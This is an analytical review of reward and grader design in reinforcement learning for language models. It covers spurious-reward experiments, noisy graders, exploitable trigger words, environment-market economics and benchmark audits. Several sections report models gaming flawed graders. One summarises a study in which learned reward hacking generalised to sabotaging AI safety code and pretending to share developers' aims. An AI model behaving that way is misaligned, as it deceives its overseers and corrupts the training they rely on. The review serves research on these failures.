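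They also argue that concave rewards make an agent attend to several objectives. Under a linear sum, the agent can often score highest by putting everything into one objective, as in the budget example with weights of 1.1 and 1. Some goods, such as left and right shoes, are nearly useless alone. If the evaluator just counts shoes, ten left shoes score the same as five pairs. Taking the square root of each count before adding gives 3.2 for the ten left shoes and 4.5 for the five pairs. This ranks them correctly, but the ten left shoes still get most of the score of the five pairs, even though no one can wear them as a pair.

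Designers often don't know the right amount, but an approximate set point can be much better than none. In the drug example, where the right dose is 10, an evaluator with a set point of 13 leads to a true value of −9, compared with −100 for one that rewards every unit. A set point is worse only where more really is better. For example, an evaluator that stopped rewarding a medical model after 100 correct diagnoses would lose useful work.

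Set points also limit the reward, but not necessarily the effort an agent puts into getting it. Consider an agent whose only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a box. Once it has made them, it may still gain by counting them again, guarding the box, or doing anything else that makes the right number slightly more certain. The designer could add a penalty for effort, but a capable agent might then create a second agent without that penalty to guard the box. A tolerance band, within which deviations are not penalized, removes the incentive to correct tiny errors in the count but not the incentive to protect the paperclips.

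Defenders of set points can reply that an agent should have many objectives, including limits on its side effects, so that excessive guarding would conflict with another objective. They can also apply diminishing returns to precautions. Both replies depend on the designer measuring the relevant side effects and counting the actions of any helper the agent creates, because changing the curve of the evaluator's other terms can't make up for leaving these out.

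## Experiments with wrong graders: when the damage is small and when it is large

Some well-known experiments on language models seem to contradict the idea that the evaluator determines what training produces, and that a badly wrong grader should therefore produce a bad model. These experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and usually gives 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

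### Training on rewards without information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answers in RLVR with progressively worse substitutes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| Reward | An attempt earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
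|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | It gives the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It gives the model's most common answer from before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | It gives a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the incorrect reward, the researchers kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer.

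Eight models without this specialization in mathematics responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The two OLMo2 models improved a lot only when correct answers were rewarded, and the Llama models mostly gained little or got worse with spurious rewards. The gains from spurious rewards were also smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, the four substitute rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

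On one model, five very different evaluators led to fairly similar scores, while on OLMo2 the choice of evaluator mattered a great deal. A researcher who tests a new reward only on Qwen could credit it with a gain that a coin-toss reward would also have produced. This risk is common. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of grader error in *Checking the Checkers*, and of the 46 that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

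### Competing explanations

A coin-toss grader rewards correct and incorrect attempts equally often, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the average advantage is zero for both. The improvement must therefore come from something other than information in the reward.

Shao and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9 percent of the answers with code and 28.0 percent of those without. Training with any of the substitute rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90 percent or more. If the model had written code in every answer and still been right 60.9 percent of the time, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, a little over half of the gain from random rewards.

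Shao and colleagues then tested this explanation by encouraging and discouraging the use of Python. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. When they withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for incorrect answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. Code is therefore only part of the explanation. They suggest that the incorrect answers were often close to the right ones, so rewarding them still reinforced mostly sound reasoning.

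These findings don't explain why random rewards would favor code. Shao and colleagues first left the exact mechanism open, but their revised version of February 2026 proposes clipping as the explanation. Clipping is a rule in GRPO that limits how far training can raise a token's probability before collecting new attempts. With a typical limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002, so clipping may favor whatever the model already does often. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, though individual runs varied widely.

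*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite. In its runs with random rewards on the same model, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The paper also calculates that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction clipping makes to it. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ordinary update has no consistent direction under random rewards. Over n updates it adds up to roughly √n times its size, whereas a steady bias from clipping would add up to n times its size. A bias one seventeenth as large would therefore catch up after about 17², or 290, updates. The conflicting runs are better evidence, but the two teams used different prompts, and this model is very sensitive to prompts.

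Chen and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how strong the model is on the training problems. They trained a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training became unstable at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when they gave it harder training problems.

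Their theory explains less than these experiments show. If c attempts in a group of G are correct, Chen and colleagues measure the damage from coin-toss rewards as the learning signal that the correct attempts lose on average:

c(G − c)/G

With 16 attempts, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 3 when either 4 or 12 are correct. In each case, the damage equals the entire signal that an accurate grader would have given. The average push towards correct answers is zero for both strong and weak models. The formula may help explain why training is steadier at 75 percent accuracy than at 50 percent, but it does not explain why accuracy rises.

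Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that when Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. This would fit the small gains on AIME 2025, although AIME problems are also harder, which could explain the small gains too.

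Chen and colleagues reject memorization as the explanation because the smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also have seen the test, did not make similar gains. This suggests that having seen the problems is not enough to produce such gains. But they say that the distilled Llama model's base and teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500, so memorization may have contributed to its improvement.

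Part of the gain may reflect a low starting score. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could greatly improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu report discrepancies between the accuracies in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardized results. If a prompt makes a model look worse than it is, training can appear to teach mathematics when it only restores the model's usual performance.

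*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows how much the prompt can contribute. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of problems. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve the math problem and show reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent after 500 steps. Without the instruction, training on the random tokens gave a sharply different result. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The effect is therefore not confined to Qwen, and it can occur when training contains no real problems to recall.

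These explanations can all be partly right. In each of them, the model could already do much of what training appeared to teach it. A random reward can make such behavior more frequent in some models, but none of these experiments shows it teaching a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### Adding a known amount of error

Coin tosses are an extreme case, since most faulty graders are right more often than not. Researchers can study these by starting with an accurate grader and corrupting its verdicts at a chosen rate. Suppose the grader wrongly fails a share a of correct attempts and wrongly passes a share b of incorrect ones, and that its errors are otherwise random. Correct attempts then score 1 − a on average and incorrect ones score b, so the gap between them is

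J = 1 − a − b

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, correct attempts average 0.8 and incorrect ones 0.1, so the grader still scores correct attempts higher, but the gap J is 0.7 instead of 1. When J is 0, its verdicts carry no information, and when J is negative, it scores incorrect attempts higher. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues that predicts slower learning when J is between 0 and 1, aimless drift when it is 0, and collapse when it is negative. Experiments on programming tasks agreed with these predictions.

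Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, which left a gap of only 0.2 between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent under clean rewards. The 4.8 percent starting score exaggerates how much it learned, since Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6 percent before training. Other models are less robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent of the rewards reversed, although a gap of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

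The damage also depends on whether errors affect whole groups or individual attempts. Plesner and colleagues lost less than 2 points when they reversed the rewards of up to 15 percent of groups, but 3.0 to 4.7 points when they reversed the rewards of just 10 percent of individual attempts. GRPO's formula may explain the difference. If all eight attempts in a group are correct, reversing the whole group leaves eight identical scores and no learning signal. Reversing a single score gives that correct attempt an advantage of about −2.6 and the other seven about 0.4 each, so the policy learns from a difference that doesn't exist.

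Wrongly passing an answer usually does more harm than wrongly failing one. At a gap of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong failures and 14.6 when most were wrong passes, compared with 20.8 without errors. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reached the same conclusion for agents that follow instructions. Its comparison is rough because an agent with no instruction reward stood in for a grader that wrongly fails everything.

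Hard tasks show how wrongly failing correct answers differs from wrongly passing incorrect ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts. If the grader wrongly fails 10 percent of correct answers, it rewards 4.5 percent of attempts, all of them correct. If it instead wrongly passes 10 percent of incorrect answers, it rewards 14.5 percent of attempts, and about two thirds of those are incorrect. Correct answers still score higher on average, but many more updates reinforce a mistake.

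Marking correct answers as wrong still harms training. Xu and colleagues raised final accuracy from 51.8 to 54.5 percent by correcting these errors where they occurred naturally in a rule-based checker. A model may also learn to avoid such errors. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

Errors tied to particular questions can do lasting damage even if the model can't exploit them. Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers as the answer key, much as Shao and colleagues had done. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the key was wrong and by 9.8 when all of it was. The two studies use different baselines, which is why they seem to disagree. Shao and colleagues emphasize the 24.1-point improvement over the untrained model, but training with their incorrect reward also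 scored 5 points lower than training on correct answers.

### Correcting for measured error

If a designer knows how often a grader is wrong in each direction, a simple formula can correct its average score. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied one to agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. Desktop programs rarely report whether a task is complete, so a second model looked at the final screenshot and the instruction and answered yes or no. The researchers measured its error rates separately on macOS, Windows and Linux, using a third of their 7,560 tasks, and replaced each verdict r with

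(r − b)/(1 − a − b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the corrected score is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. A completed task passes 80 percent of the time, so it earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1 on average. A failed task earns 0 on average. The corrected score is therefore right on average, although individual verdicts can still be wrong.

Sumyk and Kosovan trained an existing agent, UI-TARS, with PPO. They tried both a single model for all three systems and a separate model for each. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on three benchmarks.

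| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| Single model, raw verdicts | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Single model, corrected | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Separate models, raw verdicts | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Separate models, corrected | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

Even the raw verdicts helped in every case. The paper's results show a gain on OSWorld, although its conclusion mentions a slight decline. With separate models, raw verdicts added an average of 7.5 points, and the correction added another 5.1.

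It is unclear why the correction helped so much. For any one operating system, it only multiplies every verdict by a positive number and subtracts a constant. The corrected scores still favor the same final screens, and a wrongly passed attempt still gets the same score as a correct one. Under GRPO, the group normalization would cancel the correction. Under PPO, the correction can change the size of the updates and add a small penalty for failure. These effects may be useful, but they don't remove the grader's mistakes. The correction could do more in the single model, because it changes how much the three systems count relative to each other, but it added only 1.6 points on average there. Training on raw verdicts multiplied by the same positive number would show whether the gain came from scale. Chance may also explain some of the difference, because each setting has only one reported result,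 with no measure of spread.

The formula also assumes that the error rates stay fixed while the agent changes. If the agent finds a kind of screen that always fools the judge, it earns a corrected reward of 1.29 every time, more than it would earn without the correction. Gupta and Joshi found no test of this type of correction against errors that an agent can learn to trigger.

### Flaws that a policy can find

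Egashira and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, tested such errors on simple arithmetic tasks. When the grader wrongly passed answers containing the trigger word "python", the model's true success rate ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under an accurate grader. When the grader instead wrongly passed answers that opened with "Certainly", the success rate leveled off at 64.3 percent. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The damage depended on how much a trigger raised the score and how often the model produced it before training. A grader can therefore have a low overall error rate at the start and still cause large damage.

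Chance affects whether a model finds a flaw. Li and colleagues trained a policy against the same yes-or-no judge in 10 runs that differed in their random seed. The policy collapsed in 5 of them, mostly because it learned to submit empty answers. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe.

Longer training gives the policy more opportunities to exploit a grader's flaws. Wang and colleagues built eight biases into judges that apply rubrics. Policies began to exploit six of them between steps 68 and 478 and never exploited the other two. A 300-step experiment, like the one by Shao and colleagues, could end before some flaws had any effect. Training can also make a grader worse. In one run, He and colleagues used the policy's current majority answer as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the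 reward kept rising. Shao and colleagues avoided this feedback by fixing their majority answers before training.

Longer training does not always make a flawed grader more harmful. Zhang trained a model for 800 steps with programming tests that passed some incorrect programs. The tests inflated the training score, but accuracy on held-out tasks did not change and the share of wrong passes did not grow. The model apparently had no way to produce more of the incorrect programs that passed.

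A random reward can thus look effective because the model already has the skill, and even a slightly faulty grader can be ruinous if the model already knows a shortcut. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on worked examples, only 1.2 percent of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to hack, but their true performance leveled off instead of collapsing. Pan and colleagues likewise found that larger networks exploited a reward that smaller ones had not.

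A trusted grader helps only if training uses it often enough. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, when an accurate grader was used every tenth step, learning that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required using one every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

### Misbehavior beyond the graded task

In those experiments, the main damage was to performance on the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that the effects can spread beyond the task. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat coding graders, either through additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, selected because their graders were known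 to be vulnerable.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. They also tested it in situations outside this training, looking for cooperation with malicious users, reasoning about harmful goals, and pretending to share its developers' aims. In another test, it worked as a coding agent on software for AI safety research, where it could sabotage the code. All of these behaviors increased, although no grader had rewarded them.

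Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. Three measures were effective: preventing the cheating itself, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. With the third measure, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that without this permission, the model learns to associate cheating with being a badly behaved system in general.

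This last result shows that the evaluator alone cannot fully explain what the model learned. The graders had the same flaws and the model exploited them either way, but changing the instructions changed what else it learned. The study also made the flaws unusually easy to find by supplying information about them and selecting vulnerable tasks. It is good evidence that learning to exploit a grader can cause wider misbehavior, but it does not measure how often this happens when a model must find the flaws itself.

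## Surveys and interviews on the human work of building evaluators

Experiments such as Park and colleagues' ablations can show that changing a reward changes the result, but they don't measure how much work it took to build the reward. Evidence about that work comes from asking the people who do it and from what companies pay for it.

### How practitioners say they design rewards

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 22 of them (92 percent) said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. If the 24 were a random sample, the share among all such practitioners would probably be between about 74 and 98 percent, well above half. That range accounts only for chance, and a sample made up mostly of academics, for example, might not reflect practice in industry. Booth and colleagues also cite a review by Knox and colleagues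 (2023) of publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, all of which reported trial-and-error reward design.

Neither result measures how much work was involved. A designer who tries four rewards in an hour (about the average in the sessions that Booth and colleagues watched) counts the same as one who spends six months on a single reward. The survey was also done before AI companies began buying graders for language models by the thousand.

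### Interviews with AI companies and their suppliers

In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from leading AI companies, smaller new labs and startups that sell training environments. They interviewed nine on calls and nine by text or email. An environment in this market is the software and files a model works with, such as a copy of a shopping website or a code repository. Suppliers often sell environments together with tasks.

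Several interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A price of $20,000 came up for especially complex software tasks, and one founder considered that price possible but rare. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures per quarter.

Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. For example, a model might search for a published solution or look up later versions of a code repository that already contain the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against such tricks. Reward hacking remained a top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

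Quality control also limited growth. One founder said the difficulty lies less in finding experts than in managing them and checking their work. A researcher at a new lab worried about contractors who secretly use a language model to do the work. Another researcher complained that many website copies are useless because their builders generate buggy code with AI.

### What the prices include

A task's price covers more than the work of building its grader. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an industry in which software engineers build the environment, while specialists such as doctors, lawyers and bankers design tasks, write expected solutions, specify how to score answers and sometimes grade the answers themselves. AI companies find these specialists through firms such as Mercor and Surge, typically for at least a quarter at a time.

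| Work | Who does it | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Building the environment | Software engineers | About $20,000 for a copy of a website, up to about $300,000 for a close copy of a product like Slack |
| Writing the task and its grader | Mostly domain experts | $200 to $2,000 per task, rarely $20,000 |
| Finding the experts | Staffing and data firms | No separate figure |
| Checking quality | Managers, engineers and other experts | No separate figure |

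Suppose a company buys a copy of Slack for $300,000 and 300 tasks at $1,000 each. The environment accounts for half the bill, and the graders for only part of the other half. If the company later adds 600 tasks to the same copy at the same price per task, the environment's share falls to a quarter. The environment is a fixed cost that can be spread over many tasks, while each new task usually needs some grading work of its own.

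The setting for a task can require a great deal of writing. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, which summarizes a report in The Atlantic, describes a simulated lawsuit over a death at an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 invented documents. Former lawyers help create such cases. After they write the Medicaid records and the death certificate, someone still has to decide what a good analysis of the case would contain.

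Coding tasks can be much cheaper because programmers have already written the graders for another purpose. Kourabi and Patel explain that the SWE-rebench benchmark began with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and the tests that came with them. An automated process kept a change only if at least one test failed without it, every failing test passed with it, and no other test broke. That left 21,336 tasks, less than 5 percent of the original changes. DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. At $200 to $2,000 each, that many custom tasks would have cost between $5 million and $49 million.

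Market prices are also a poor measure of hours worked. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a product costs about four to five times as much if the seller promises not to sell it to anyone else. The premium pays for lost sales, since the labor is the same either way. The startup Halluminate, which builds simulated finance work for training models, has nine employees and claims annualized revenue above $50 million, according to Inc. Russia. That is more than $5.5 million per employee. Contractors may do much of the work, but the figure could equally reflect high margins.

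Dataconomy reported that Mechanize, another environment company, was offering engineers up to $500,000 a year. That is about $2,000 per working day, so one day of such an engineer's time would use up the full price of a task at the top of the usual range. Most tasks must therefore be built by lower-paid workers, take only hours, or be made in batches that share the same engineering work.

### Tasks that a model sometimes solves

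Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task that it always or never solves, even if the grader is perfectly accurate. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2 percent, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success about 73 percent of the time, and a group of 128 does about 92 percent of the time.

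One interviewee suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0, 5 and 30 percent of the time, because tasks it can't solve at first can become learnable during training. A buyer might then discard a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 percent, probably because the same compute improves the model more on tasks it has yet to master. A task at 70 percent still provides a training signal, since nearly every large group of attempts contains both successes and failures.

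A pass rate of zero creates extra work because the task may be hard, it may be impossible, or the grader may be rejecting correct answers. One founder wanted a second person to solve such a task, without seeing the answer, before it was used for training, which means paying another expert.

Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that environments must become about twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving the leading models, according to Inc. Russia. If cost rose in proportion, replacing a $1,000 task a year later would cost $2,800 to $4,000. Wu's company sells these environments, so his estimate needs outside confirmation, but the need to replace tasks follows from the pass rates.

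### The cost of a task and the cost of training on it

The best-known estimate of training compute per task is $2,400. It comes from Mechanize, which benefits if AI companies decide to pay more for tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, obtained it as follows:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 uses = $2,400

The $2,400 figure uses a forecast of the number of tokens. When they wrote, in August 2025, attempts at difficult tasks averaged around 100,000 tokens, which gives a cost of $480. They assumed that attempts would become five times as long within a year. Barber and Denain repeat the $2,400 as an estimate of what companies spend, without mentioning that it relies on a forecast.

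Erdil and colleagues use the $15 price that customers paid for output from xAI's model Grok 4 because a company that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell that computing time. This is reasonable if customers would have bought the time; otherwise, the company's only cost is running the chips, without the seller's margin.

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt separately guesses that training on a hard software task takes 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total, though he says he is unsure of the exact numbers. Mechanize assumes 320 attempts, which is well within his range, but puts the cost of each at $7.50, which is above it.

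That disagreement affects how much to spend on task quality. Suppose a $100 task has a 60 percent chance of being sound, a $1,000 task has a 90 percent chance, and training on an unsound task wastes the compute.

| Compute per task | Total cost per sound task, buying at $100 | Total cost per sound task, buying at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $240 | $567 | $1,378 |
| $1,700 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $2,400 | $4,167 | $3,778 |

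The expensive task is the better purchase only if compute costs more than $1,700 per task. The Mechanize estimate is above that level, and all of Greenblatt's range is below it. The example leaves out the further damage done when a model learns to exploit an unsound grader. Including that damage would favor the expensive task at lower compute costs too.

Erdil and colleagues predicted that AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain collected about five months later were still below that.

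### Total spending

Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, puts Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments in the tens of millions of dollars a year and projects that it will grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still be less than $500 million.

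Wing VC has its own stake in the market, since Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, lists it among the investors in a company that builds environments. But this stake doesn't explain why its figure is so much lower, because an investor has reason to make a market look large. A budget under discussion may not be spent, and the two figures may also cover different products.

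Either amount is small compared with compute spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). At that rate, $1 billion a year on environments would equal about 6 percent of this spending, and $500 million about 3 percent. The total includes the cost of serving customers, so environments would be a larger share of training costs alone.

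More recent reports show a growing trade but don't cover graders separately. Inc. Russia reports that Scale AI, a data company, said in February 2026 that nearly half of its new training-data projects involved reinforcement learning environments. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, from autumn 2026, estimates that American firms are selling about half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI companies, and environments are only part of that. It also describes products whose first version had a faulty rubric or a buggy copy of an application. Chinese companies have reportedly bought the same products that American companies had already used, partly because they knew these worked. If so, some buyers are paying for products whose quality an earlier customer has already checked.

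These figures also omit work that AI companies do themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies had recently brought substantially more of it in-house. They do this partly to avoid paying suppliers' margins and to keep their training priorities secret. Suppliers often don't know whether a customer uses their product for reinforcement learning or to collect examples for ordinary training, so they have little way of knowing how much a better grader improved the final model. The AI companies can measure this more easily, but they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

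### Whether evaluators are the bottleneck

An input is the bottleneck if spending more on it would improve the result more than spending the same amount on anything else. Even a cheap input can be the bottleneck, such as a small part that a factory is short of. Similarly, an AI company with billions of dollars of chips can be short of sound tasks.

The interviews support a version of this claim. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality. This suggests that demand was growing faster than suppliers could expand. However, this bottleneck is in the suppliers' business, and the AI companies could still gain more from extra chips or better algorithms. Finding out which helps most would require spending equal amounts on more tasks, better-checked tasks and more compute, then comparing the trained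 models.

Greenblatt expects better environments to matter substantially but doubts that they are the main driver of progress. In his view, companies were already improving environments in 2024 and 2025, so the gains are part of the existing trend. He calculates that $1 billion could buy a million environments at $1,000 each. Money alone might therefore eventually relieve a shortage of environments, though he expects any expansion that relies on human labor to be slow.

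Philosopher Toby Ord gives reasons to think compute is the tighter limit. In *How well does RL scale*, he estimates that raising a model's score on a benchmark from 20 to 80 percent takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. He bases the estimate on OpenAI's published training curves, which don't show to what extent better tasks or graders would have reduced the compute needed.

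*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that a model learns very little from each attempt. A pass/fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. If an attempt at a difficult task takes more than a million tokens, the model gets less than one bit per million tokens. At a pass rate of 2 percent, near the minimum that interviewees wanted, a grade carries about 0.14 bits on average.

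But the amount of information also depends on the grader. A score from 0 to 10 can carry up to about 3.5 bits, provided different scores reflect real differences in quality. Better grading could thus reduce the compute a model needs, so it is hard to say whether grading or compute is scarcer without measuring both.

In robotics, most of the attention now goes to demonstrations, which are recordings of people or robots performing tasks. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* draws on a journalist's conversations with dozens of founders, engineers and researchers about the need for these recordings. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has only 3,500 hours. Because the interviews were about demonstrations, they can't be used to compare that shortage with the work of writing rewards. Some skills, such as walking, can be learned largely in simulation,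 where demonstrations matter less and the reward matters more.

### The case for a separate research field

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the main shortage is of knowledge. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he argues that the reward function is a tiny part of a system's code but has an enormous influence on its behavior. If a programmer swaps the rewards for winning and losing a board game, the same algorithm becomes expert at losing. Yet he reckons a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will typically spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI mostly study how the brain learns from rewards and neglect the innate drives that supply them.

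He is concerned with future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, which he considers a likely path to human-level AI, and not with today's language models. He wants researchers to find out what kind of reward, if any, would make such an agent care about people. A penalty for lying, for example, in practice penalizes only the lies the evaluator detects. Hiring more reviewers would catch more lies, but the agent would still do best by telling the ones they miss.

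In his essay, Byrnes contrasts how easily people learn to drive with the years and billions of dollars that self-driving cars have required. One reader objected that people start with years of everyday experience and drive on roads redesigned around human abilities, so the comparison is weak evidence about rewards. Another, commenting on the LessWrong copy, called rewards only one part of a larger design space that includes pretraining and the environment, and doubted that any single number could remain safe under heavy optimization. A third asked how the proposed field would differ from existing work on learning rewards from human behavior. Byrnes replied on the Alignment Forum that the field should include that work, along with reward shaping and rewards for curiosity.

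*The Reward Problem*, a workshop paper, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of the work, and urges researchers to stop writing rewards by hand. It compares hand-written rewards to what Alan Turing called "the human brake" on computing. Byrnes's example of lying is a problem for that proposal too, because an automatically designed reward can't penalize an undetected lie either.

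## Audits of graders in use and methods for checking a reward

Suppliers of training tasks say checking a grader takes many rounds of work. Audits of published graders show that many faults can remain even after expert review. Most of these faults concern what the grader measures. To find an error in the shape of the reward, a designer has to compare the score with what people want across the whole range of behavior an agent might reach.

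### Three benchmark audits

The most detailed audits cover benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems based on issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A solution must pass every test, including those that failed before the change and those that check that nothing else broke. OpenAI chose the problems in 2024, after three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

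In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138, or 82 problems:

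- In 49 problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name would fail.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One set of tests came from a code change that fixed three issues, but the description covered only one of them.
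- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

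FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI, had a higher error rate. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing 12. A month earlier, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flagged problems before any correction.

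Mathematicians had reviewed these problems before. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. The error rate from the 2026 revision is more than eight times as high. That revision may have covered newer problems and counted smaller errors, but the human reviewers probably also missed many errors.

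### What the percentages mean

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that a capable model often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so they are more common among those problems than in the full benchmark. If the 362 problems OpenAI did not audit were all sound, the rate for the full benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4 percent. The true rate is probably higher, because some of those 362 are likely to have faults.

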